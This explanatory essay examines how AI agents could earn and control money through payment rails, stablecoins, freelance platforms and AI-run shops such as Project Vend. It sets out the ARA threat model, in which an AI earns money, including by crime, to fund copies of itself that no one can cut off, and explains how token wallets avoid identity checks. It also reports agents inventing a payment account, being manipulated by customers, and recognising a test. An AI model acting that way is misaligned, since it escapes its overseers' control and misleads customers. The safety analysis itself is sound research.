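# How AI agents can earn, hold and move money online

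## What it means for software to have money

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, such as a web browser, a programming environment or an email account. Some of these tools let it move money. An agent can place an order in an online shop, instruct a trading platform or sign a transfer of digital tokens through the same web pages and programming interfaces that people and companies use. Can a system that acts only through a computer gather money this way, or does its lack of a body and legal identity stop it?

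An agent's lack of a body is a smaller obstacle to having money than its lack of a legal identity. Most money already consists of database entries, and most people move theirs by typing. But banks and similar firms must by law establish who a customer is before they open an account, a procedure called an identity check or KYC ("know your customer"). An agent has no passport to show and is not a legal person.

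An agent cannot own money in the ordinary legal sense, so "having" money has to mean controlling it. An agent controls money to the extent that it can direct where the money goes and nobody else can easily overrule it. An agent's principal is the person or company that it acts for and that answers for what it does. Much of the confusion about agents with money comes from losing track of whether the agent or its principal has control.

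### Where the question came from

The question took its present form in 2023, in a report on dangerous capabilities from the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit (the team later became the independent evaluator METR). Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, described a cluster of abilities that they named "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. An AI system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

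- earn money, for instance by freelancing or by cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and scaffolding (the program around the model that lets it act) on new machines, and improve itself;
- notice that a strategy is failing and switch to a different one.

Money comes first on the list because it pays for the computers that copies of a model run on. A system with no income and no stolen machines depends on somebody who pays the bill and can stop paying. Kinniment and colleagues worried about a system that nobody could cut off this way. Given years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, it could spend its income on more copies, faster computation, training better successors, or paying people to commit crimes. That would make it much harder to put an upper limit on the damage, which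 is why they treated ARA as a threshold rather than one more skill to measure.

A system can meet the threshold without being able to steal its own weights or escape its developer's control. Somebody else might leak or steal the weights, and the team wanted a test that would still help assess the risk if that happened.

This definition ties earning to copying, but either can happen without the other. An agent could earn a decent income without ever copying itself, and a stolen model could spread over hijacked computers with no income at all. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) places the two abilities at separate levels. An agent first covers its own costs, and only at the next level can it move and copy itself across machines.

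### Account money and token money

Digital money has two basic forms. Account money is a claim on a firm. For example, a bank balance of $100 is the bank's promise to pay $100 to a customer whose identity it has checked. Token money is an entry on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. In practice, it belongs to whoever holds its private key, a long secret number that authorises transfers. A wallet is software that stores these keys.

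Economists usually distinguish account systems from token systems by what has to be verified. An account system has to verify who is paying, while a token system has to verify that the thing changing hands is genuine. Cash is the standard example of a token, since someone selling a coffee needs to know that the banknote is real but nothing about the buyer.

*Token- or Account-Based?* (2020), published on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, argues against this distinction because Bitcoin fits both definitions. A bitcoin address works like an account, and the private key is the proof of identity that unlocks it, but the network also checks the coin itself by tracing its history. The post suggests retiring the terms. That is a reasonable objection to the classification, but for an agent the important difference is where the proof of identity comes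 from. A bank relies on documents that a state issued to a person, while any computer can generate a bitcoin key in a fraction of a second without anyone's permission.

Many holders of token money leave their keys with a company, which may then treat them much as a bank would. Controlling an asset on its owner's behalf is called custody; in self-custody, the owner alone holds the keys. *The next-generation monetary and financial system* (2025) distinguishes "hosted" from "unhosted" wallets. It was published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks. Exchanges that provide hosted wallets put new users through checks that should in principle resemble a bank's, so for an agent, a hosted wallet is much closer to a bank account than the word "wallet" suggests. An unhosted wallet involves no intermediary and therefore no identity check, and anyone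 with an internet connection can set one up.

A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer promises to keep it worth one unit of a currency, usually the dollar. This makes it a claim on a firm, like a bank deposit, but the firm often does not know who holds the token. About $320 billion in stablecoins was in circulation at the end of May 2026, according to BIS's *Anchoring trust in money* (2026), compared with trillions of dollars in bank deposits.

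### One payment of $100, made two ways

A payment rail is a system that carries payments, such as a card network, a bank transfer system or a blockchain. Suppose a shopkeeper owes a web designer $100 and pays over FedNow, the instant payment rail that the US Federal Reserve runs. As the BIS describes domestic payments, the transfer consists of changes to three sets of books: the shopkeeper's bank reduces the shopkeeper's balance by $100, the designer's bank raises the designer's balance by $100, and the central bank shifts $100 from the shopkeeper's bank's account to the designer's bank's account.

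An AI agent can be refused before it makes any payment, because it may not qualify for an account. Under the Federal Reserve's *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2025), payer and payee must each have a US deposit account with a participating bank, or be a participating institution themselves. Participants must run customer due diligence programmes and screen customers against sanctions lists. A non-bank firm with an account may send or receive money on behalf of somebody else only if that party is resident or otherwise domiciled in the United States, a condition that is hard to apply to a program. Payment firms also often demand a passport or driving licence to open an account, according to *CBDCs*, a BIS chapter on digital money issued by central banks.

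Then the shopkeeper presses "send". The Wisconsin Bankers Association's *Executive Letter* sets out what happens next:

1. The shopkeeper's bank screens the payment by its own rules, and can stop it there.
2. The bank submits a message to FedNow, which checks it, for example for correct format, and can turn it back.
3. FedNow passes the contents to the designer's bank and asks whether that bank intends to accept.

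In the design that the Federal Reserve described in *Asked and answered* (2021), each payment had a time limit of 20 seconds from the time stamp on the sending bank's instruction, so that no payment could be left unresolved. If a bank settles through a larger bank's account at the Federal Reserve, the payment also needs the larger bank's cooperation. Governments can also stop payments, because banks are bound by sanctions law and court orders.

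Now take the same $100 in USDC, the dollar stablecoin of the company Circle, and let both sides use self-custody. The shopkeeper's wallet signs a transfer with the private key and sends it out to the blockchain. Validators, the participants who propose and confirm new blocks of transactions, add it to the ledger in return for a fee. (The fee is normally payable in the blockchain's own coin. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for blockchain infrastructure for agents, describes programmable wallets that can pay it in other tokens, which saves an agent an errand.)

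If one validator leaves out a cryptocurrency transfer, another can include it. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, observe that stopping such transfers requires control of a majority of the network's computers, which is hard to get. A designer can also give software a balance without a bank's approval.

That leaves Circle, which could be a serious obstacle. According to its published policy, it can block any individual address on every blockchain where it issues its stablecoins. A blocked address can neither send nor receive them, and its whole balance freezes because Circle cannot block individual tokens. The company promises to use this power only when the security of its network is at stake or when a law or legal order requires it. Qu and colleagues write that cryptographic wallets "cannot be disabled at the protocol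 level". That is true of the wallet, but Circle can still freeze the stablecoins in it. Bitcoin has no issuer who could freeze it, but nobody promises to keep its dollar value stable.

Two more parties may be able to refuse. If either side uses a hosted wallet, the company that holds the keys can refuse. If the designer wants dollars in a bank, the tokens have to go through an off-ramp, a service that exchanges them for bank money. Circle itself offers accounts to customers, but its *Legal & Privacy* terms require identity verification at registration and let the company reject applicants at its sole discretion.

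About as many parties can refuse a token payment as a bank payment, but a bank payment needs both banks' agreement, while a token payment goes through unless someone blocks it. The company best placed to block it usually doesn't know who is paying. This accounts for most of the appeal of tokens for software that has no identity documents.

It is also a choice that people could reverse, at least for stablecoins. The BIS suggested in 2025 that issuers could block every address by default and unblock only those whose holders had passed an identity check. A year later, it reported that some jurisdictions were moving towards rules that confine stablecoins to verified addresses.

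### Whose money the agent moves

People use "an agent with money" for three different arrangements: delegated spending, a wallet that a principal has funded, and a self-funding agent.

In delegated spending, the principal keeps the money and gives the agent a delegated credential, a limited permission such as a card token with a spending cap. Marino and Juels point to several products that let agents buy things for consumers using existing payment networks and bank accounts. The agent doesn't need to pass an identity check because the principal passed one when the account was opened. The agent can move large sums this way without accumulating any, so it has nothing left if the principal cancels the credential.

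To give an agent a funded wallet, the principal puts tokens into a wallet and gives the agent use of the key. Terminal of Truths, a well-known agent, received a wallet containing a joke cryptocurrency in this way. Such an agent can move the whole balance without anyone's approval, but whether it has full control depends on who else has the key. If the principal kept a copy, they can empty the wallet at any time. Otherwise, they can still switch the agent off, but the money may then stay on the ledger permanently, because no bank can restore access when a private key is lost.

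An agent that relies on money it was given will eventually run out, however freely it is allowed to spend. A self-funding agent covers its running costs from its own income, without money from a principal. Qu and colleagues set the threshold for this at break-even, where expected revenue at least equals operating costs.

Programmable wallets help an agent hold and spend money, but they do not bring in revenue. Some of the literature passes over this gap rather quickly. *The Agent Economy* argues that agents without financial autonomy remain dependent on human sponsors, then describes agents that spend part of their revenue on renting computers and hiring other agents. Marino and Juels argue that the mere ability to access cryptocurrency should count as a dangerous capability, because acquiring cryptocurrency is practically the same as acquiring resources. The premise is fair, but an agent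 that can access cryptocurrency must still acquire some before it can buy computing time. Access does remove one obstacle, the need for a bank that will accept the agent as a customer.

People also confuse how freely an agent spends with where its money came from. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys security problems in commerce by agents. It defines an autonomous financial agent as software built on large language models that holds assets or payment instruments over time, plans and executes transactions independently, needs no human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges and payment networks. The survey deliberately counts self-custody wallets, custodial accounts and delegated credentials as "digital wallets". It grades autonomy from Level 0, where the agent only advises, to Level 3, where humans set broad goals and constraints but don't oversee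 individual transactions.

This makes sense for a survey of security, because an attacker who tricks an agent can misuse a card token as well as a private key. But an agent at Level 3 may manage only its principal's savings, and it could not keep operating once the principal withdrew them. Conversely, an agent could cover all its costs from its own sales while a human approved every payment above ten dollars.

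Paying its own way doesn't make an agent independent either. Qu and colleagues note that a self-funding agent still runs on a particular host, or through an account tied to somebody's verified identity, and that shutting down the host can disable the agent whatever its balance. They also consider who would get the profits if such agents copied themselves. Each copy might keep its own wallet, all might share one with the developer, or each might pay the developer a share of any surplus above a set level, as a kind of tax. They expect the versions that pay the developer to appear early, since developers have a reason to build them. If they are right, the money from the first self-funding agents will go to an identifiable person who quite possibly has a bank account.

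## Selling work on freelance platforms

Freelance work is in some ways an easy place for an AI agent to start earning its own money, because the client sends a written brief, the seller sends back files, and the two may never speak. Agents can now do a fair share of such jobs to a professional standard. But platforms pay the account holder, not whoever did the work, and clients are buying fewer of the small jobs that AI does well.

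### From registration to payout

Upwork and Fiverr are large online marketplaces for freelance work. A fixed-price sale on such a platform usually goes like this:

1. The seller registers and fills in a profile. Upwork and Fiverr can both ask for a government identity document and a live image of the person it belongs to.
2. The seller finds a client. On Upwork, as Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, describe it, clients either post a job and receive proposals, or search the profiles and invite people to apply.
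3. The two sides agree on a price, and the client pays it into escrow, an account that neither side can draw on until the client accepts the work.
4. The seller delivers the files.
5. The client accepts them, asks for changes or opens a dispute, and can leave a public score and comments.
6. The platform releases the escrow to the seller's balance, less a fee.
7. The seller withdraws the balance to a bank account or payment service.

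An agent can get through delivery and acceptance if its files are good enough, but registration and payout depend on who the seller is. An agent with no identity documents may never get to place a bid, and one that somehow registered could finish a job and still be unable to withdraw the money.

Much of the evidence that clients use to judge a bidder's skill is personal history. Before they hire, they see a freelancer's education, past employers, portfolio, ratings and hourly rate. Of the roughly 50,000 Upwork freelancers in Siddiq and Zhang's sample, 97% listed their education and 98% their employment history. An agent would have to leave the education and employment fields empty or invent something.

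The simple way for an agent to sell work on these platforms is through a principal with a verified account. The principal registers the account and withdraws the money, and the agent does everything in between. The balance belongs to the principal, who decides whether the agent gets any of it.

In Siddiq and Zhang's data, 39% of contracts paid by the hour rather than a fixed price. Hourly contracts suit an agent badly. If it finishes in ten minutes what takes a person ten hours, it would still collect the full fixed price, but it would earn almost nothing by billing its time honestly.

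### How often a client would accept the work

The best evidence on this comes from the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a test based on real freelance jobs. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for AI, built it (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). They hired 358 freelancers with verified Upwork accounts and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After much filtering, and with a few dozen projects from other sources, they had 240 projects.

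Each project has a brief, the input files, and the deliverable a professional produced. One requires a 3D model and photorealistic renders of a client's engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Another requires a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and the only input supplied is the voiceover. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, and many involve video, design, audio, architecture or computer-aided design.

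The professionals also reported what each job had cost and how long it took. The total came to $143,991 and more than 6,000 hours. The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours. The average price is about three times the median, because the most expensive projects cost over $10,000. (Mazeika and colleagues give an average of $632.60. Dividing the total by 240 gives $600, which is the figure used below.)

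Three human evaluators separately compare the AI's deliverable with the professional's, and the majority decides. The AI passes if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's did and a reasonable client would accept it. Evaluators give no partial credit, but they forgive small flaws if the professional's version had similar ones. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, and the team rechecked every pass by hand.

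The RLI excludes some of the hardest work for an agent: jobs that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting months to see results, as in search engine optimisation. It also excludes content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects and Mazeika and colleagues would have learned little from including them.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months

When the RLI came out in October 2025, the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Many of the failures were crude. Across the agents tested, 36% of deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. Failures included an 8-second video where the client had asked for 8 minutes.

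By July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the new model at its "high" effort setting, which is not its highest.

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | Mazeika and colleagues |
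| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | Anthropic |

Press reports from July, such as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, give Fable 5 a completion rate of 16.1%. US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology report. The final rate of 15.8% implies that Fable 5 completed three of the remaining 22.

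The rise to 15.8% came only partly from better models. In 2025, the testers let an agent spend at most $30 on a project, and the average deliverable cost $2.34 to produce. For the 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety raised the budget to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens (the units of text that developers pay for) cost more. Each agent got up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor if the job needed one, and a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs. The models ran in Claude Code and Codex CLI, the coding agents that developers use every day, with an added tool for looking at the screen, clicking and typing.

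The Center for AI Safety also added a "worker-critic loop", because agents tend to overrate their own work. A separate critic agent opens the finished files, checks them against the brief as a demanding client might, and sends them back for revision until they pass or the money runs out. The Center found that this improved results, but it changed the models and the set-up together, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

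On the RLI, agents' success rate stays flat or rises slightly as the time a professional needed goes up, whereas in programming they do well on short jobs and badly on long ones. A skilled person can transcribe music quickly, but the models tested in mid-2026 still couldn't do it. A piece of digital art might take a person hours and a model minutes. An agent therefore can't find the jobs it will succeed at simply by bidding on the small ones.

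### Judges that are too generous

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to build an automated judge, an agent that opened both deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center calibrated the judge on four older models until its overall pass rate matched that of human evaluators, about 3%.

The judge was much too lenient on newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.25% and 8.33% respectively. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. The problem is that checking a deliverable takes the same skills as making one. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude, untextured 3D model that looked nothing like it. A judge that can't operate the 3D software properly won't notice the mismatch.

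An agent that sells its work has the same problem, because it has to decide what is good enough to send. If it delivered only what such a judge approved, at most 44% of the Opus 4.8 deliverables it sent would have satisfied a human evaluator (8.33 divided by 18.8), even if the judge never rejected good work. That would be much better than 8%, but most clients would still get bad work.

### A harder standard

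In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) singles out the RLI score as a large and important gain, and says it is enough by itself to show that the model can handle tasks that were previously impossible. The research institute Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and got a less favorable result.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) grade AI models on tasks that Epoch does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, as they would grade a colleague. The test covered 11 tasks and six models, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The top two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the rubric. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of a new group of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard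 for employees.

These findings are compatible. The RLI team cleaned its projects so that the brief and input files contain everything needed, and a model succeeds by matching one freelancer on one job. Epoch's tasks also require the model to work out the context itself, and they judge it by the standard of an employee whom colleagues rely on. A freelance client probably expects less than Epoch does, but may also write a vaguer brief than those in the RLI. I expect clients to accept less than 41.3% of the work from a seller who relies on raw job posts, though neither test measures this.

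### What one project would earn

An agent's expected profit on a project it has been hired for is the chance of acceptance times the price, minus the platform's fee, minus the cost of running the model, which the agent pays whether or not the client accepts.

At the average RLI price of $600 and Fable 5.2's rate of 41.3%, expected revenue is $248 per project, or $223 after an assumed 10% platform fee. The cost of running the model is less certain. A low figure is $26.54, the average cost per task when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.2 through its own benchmarks (cited in O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). A high figure is $150, the most that Fable 5 could spend on an RLI project.

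| Model and rate | Price of accepted work | Model cost | Expected profit per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, 41.3% | $600 | $26.54 | $196 |
| Fable 5.2, 41.3% | $600 | $150 | $73 |
| Fable 5.2, 41.3% | $287 | $26.54 | $80 |
| Fable 5.2, 41.3% | $287 | $150 | −$43 |
| Fable 5, 15.8% | $600 | $150 | −$65 |

The $287 rows are for the case where agents succeed mostly on cheap projects. Manus completed 2.5% of the RLI's projects in 2025 but earned only $1,720, or 1.2% of their total value. That is $287 per success, less than half the average project price. Most of the other agents earned even less per success, such as Grok 4, whose five successes were worth $858 in all. These samples are tiny, and earnings per success have to get closer to the average price as agents complete more of the projects, so $287 is probably too low for Fable 5.2. But $600 is probably too high, because the freelancers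 who supplied the projects had earned an average of $23,364 over 89 jobs, or about $260 a job.

Manus also comes out ahead on paper. Its $1,720 in earnings over 240 attempts averages about $7 each, or $6.45 after the fee, against an average model cost of $2.34. An agent could therefore fail 39 clients out of 40 and still make a profit, as long as its failed attempts cost little and clients kept hiring it. The main flaw in this calculation is that clients would not keep hiring an agent with that record.

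### Getting hired, and getting hired again

Even established freelancers often go without work. Siddiq and Zhang's sample contains only people who had at least one Upwork contract in 2022, yet these freelancers got no contract in 52% of the quarters studied and averaged 2.17 contracts per quarter. At that rate, an agent making $73 to $196 per project would earn roughly $630 to $1,700 a year from one account. Some people in the sample had presumably stopped looking for work there and left their profiles up, so a seller who bids constantly might do better. The agent could do far more work, but each extra account would need another person to pass the identity check.

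Bids cost money too. If each one costs $2 to prepare and submit and the agent wins one in forty, it spends $80 per contract, more than the $73 margin. Fluent writing also helps less than it once did. Siddiq and Zhang cite a study by Cui and colleagues (2025) of an AI cover-letter tool on an online labour market. The tool led applicants to tailor their letters more closely to the job, but tailoring became a weaker predictor of hearing back.

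A low success rate could also hurt a seller's ratings. At 41.3%, a new seller has about a 7% chance of satisfying all of its first three clients, if one result doesn't affect the next. Earlier research that Siddiq and Zhang review suggests that clients first try cheaper workers with weaker reputations, then shift to more reputable ones after a bad experience.

The RLI is too strict in one respect. A real client can ask for changes instead of rejecting the work, or may knowingly accept something worse than a professional's work because it is cheap. But a client can also open a dispute, which can tie up the escrow and requires someone to argue the seller's side. A principal could handle the difficult cases, but that would take up the principal's time.

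### Cheaper rivals and fewer small jobs

Siddiq and Zhang studied whether AI had changed what clients look for, using data on 49,610 Upwork freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They used each freelancer's profile, record and hourly rate to predict how many contracts they would get, and calculated how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction. They then compared job categories more and less exposed to AI, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

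In the categories most exposed to AI, information about a freelancer's skills, education and reputation lost about 7.8% of its predictive importance relative to a category with no exposure, while the importance of price rose by about 1.1%. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers, and the effects were still growing when the data ended. Siddiq and Zhang call this commoditisation. If AI makes everyone's output more alike, clients have less reason to pay extra for a particular person. Their data is limited because they saw profiles only as they stood in March 2026 and missed anyone who had closed an account by then.

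Clients care slightly less about degrees and past employers, so an agent with neither gains a little. But 7.8% is a modest change, and a newcomer still has to compete with people who have years of good ratings and use AI themselves.

SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), which summarises the same study, reports that overall demand in the exposed categories fell by about 7%. The decline seems to be worst for the small, entry-level jobs an agent would start with. Upwork's management acknowledged in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less, according to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese business report. The median RLI project, at $200, is well below that limit. The Chinese report also cites the data firm Vollna's count of more than 2.2 million Upwork postings in 2025, in which writing jobs fell by 32% and translation jobs by 20%. In the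 first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Upwork has since cut its 2026 revenue forecast to between $730 million and $750 million, partly because it expects "a heightened pace of AI-related automation", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that projects involving AI have larger budgets and require more work than other projects. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that their fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher than those of other postings in the same kind of work and month, but their posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Hourly contracts for AI projects ran to about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. These figures are correlations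 from different sets of contracts, but they suggest that AI projects have larger budgets mainly because they involve more work.

For a person, that means more work at about the same hourly pay. An agent might benefit more, since its costs don't depend on how long the job would take a person, and its success rate on the RLI doesn't fall as jobs take people longer. It would have trouble getting these jobs, though. Nearly half of the AI-related IT and networking projects on Upwork ask for expert-level experience, according to 虎嗅网.

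Competition among agents would also push prices down, since others could undercut any agent that charges much more than its break-even price. With Fable 5.2's success rate and a 10% platform fee, an agent breaks even at about $71 per accepted project if the model costs $26.54 per attempt, and at about $404 if it costs $150. Clients can also run the model themselves and save the platform fee, as many buyers of small writing and translation jobs apparently now do, but they would then have to work out which four deliverables in ten are good. A seller who could do that sorting reliably could charge for it, but for now it requires a person.

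## Running an online shop or service

Unlike a freelancer, who has to wait for a client, a shopkeeper decides what to sell and at what price, and keeps whatever is left after costs. AI agents now reliably make money running simulated shops, but most of the real businesses they have run have lost money. This is partly because the agents made bad decisions and partly because they faced rent, wages and a lack of customers, which would hurt any shopkeeper.

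### Which jobs need hands

A shop earns the difference between what customers pay for goods and what it pays for them. This margin has to cover shipping, payment fees, refunds, advertising and all other expenses. Most of the work is clerical. An agent can research products, write listings, set prices, email suppliers and answer complaints. To take card payments, it needs an account with a payment company, and opening one normally requires an identity check.

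A shop that sells physical goods also needs someone to store, pack and post them, and to inspect returns. An agent can hire companies online to do all of this. A fulfilment warehouse stores a shop's stock and ships it for a fee per order, a dropshipping supplier sends its own stock straight to the customer, and a print-on-demand firm makes each mug or T-shirt after someone has ordered it. Paying these companies reduces the agent's profit margin, but it lets the agent sell physical goods without having a body.

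Selling digital goods, such as templates and e-books, requires no physical work, and an extra copy costs almost nothing to deliver. A paid software service is similar, except that the seller has to pay for servers and keep the service working for customers. Margins are much better than on physical goods, but anyone with access to the same model can make a rival product in an afternoon.

### Claude's office shop

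Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the best-documented shop run by an AI. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety by putting agents in charge of businesses, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers on Slack. It was instructed to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

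Claudius had been told that Andon Labs' staff would restock the fridge for an hourly fee, but not that they also played the part of the wholesaler. Its email tool couldn't send real emails.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual items but bad at making money from them. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes, a craze among the staff, without checking what they cost. The shop's net worth fell most steeply when Claudius bought a batch of the cubes to sell for less than it had paid. It also sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

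Claudius gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were about 99% of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it offered them again within days. The shop lost money over the month.

For the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and changed much of the set-up:

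- Claudius got software for tracking customers and orders, and could always see what it had paid for each item.
- It could browse suppliers' websites and create payment links, so that customers paid before it ordered for them.
- Its instructions required it to research the cost and delivery time of a new product before quoting a price.
- A separate agent, Clothius, designed and sold custom clothing and other branded goods.
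- Another agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set sales targets.

The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic credits the compulsory research in particular, which made quotes higher and slower to produce but more realistic. Clothius made a decent profit on many of its products. The chief executive was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared most of its weaknesses.

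The improved shop still depended on people. Claudius could not make payments, so a human checked every purchase, and others delivered the goods and stocked the shelves. Staff also had to step in when the two agents were about to sign a contract for 400 pounds of onions at a price fixed months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids. Another time, Claudius accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee was now its chief executive.

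Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to break the system. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the reporters talked it into giving away its whole inventory.

Andon Labs had similar results elsewhere. By August 2025, it had agents running seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts their combined sales at just over $14,000 and says that no agent had made a meaningful profit, even though staff intervened regularly. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then agreed to let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. During the same promotion, it offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent eventually asked Andon Labs for help and cancelled the orders.

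### A simulated year with a vending machine

Project Vend grew out of a simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), which tested whether models could run a virtual vending machine over a long period. Each task was easy, but a run took more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed, for instance because it misread a delivery schedule and then got stuck in a "meltdown" loop. These failures didn't clearly coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them. Petersson also ran the test for safety reasons, because many scenarios in which AI becomes dangerous require it to acquire capital.

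Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current and harder version, gives a model $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. The model finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the vending machine, and pays $2 a day for the location. If it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, the run ends. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, trusted firms go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over several runs.

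| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

The figures for GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The best models work at a steady pace all year and get good prices by haggling or finding other suppliers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times the top score. That figure is a calculation, and no person has actually earned it.

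Claude Fable 5.2, which did very well on freelance projects, came only twelfth in a simulation of running a vending machine for a year. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model recognised the test and even recalled details from the simulation's paper about how it sets demand. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy and customer complaints as part of the test. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and negotiated poorly. Its suspicion may have made it cautious, in which case the score is weak evidence of how it would run a real shop.

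### Shops with rent and staff

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and put an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, in charge of stock, prices, suppliers and hiring. Luna had $100,000 and a corporate credit card. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that early visitors found many candles, two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game and no price tags. Luna did arrange for local artists to supply goods on consignment, according to *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in its name. This was sensible because a shop pays for consigned goods only after it sells them.

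By September, the $100,000 was down to $60,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon and wrote that its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. The rent is $7,500 a month. If it comes out of the same budget, five months' rent would account for $37,500 of the $40,000 decline, which would mean that sales roughly covered the other costs or that somebody else is paying them.

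Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, managed by an agent called Mona. The café took in more than $4,000 in its first fourteen days, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Mona sold one customer 300 coffee vouchers for $952 and charged a startup $317 to name a pastry after it for three months.

The café still ran through its money quickly. In May, it had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that by June, the starting budget of 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) had fallen to 18,486 kronor (about $1,700), a drop of 94% in under three months. Mona's list of opening tasks included a $13,000 deposit, so if the café paid this from its own budget and can get it back, almost half the drop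 is not a real loss.

### Why the simulated shops do better

Costs are the most obvious difference. A location in Vending-Bench 2 costs $2 a day, while Andon Market's rent is about $250 a day. The simulated agent also moves stock by calling a software tool, so it has no wages to pay. Its customers arrive according to a formula based on the weather, the season and the price, so it never has to persuade anyone to visit a shop they haven't heard of.

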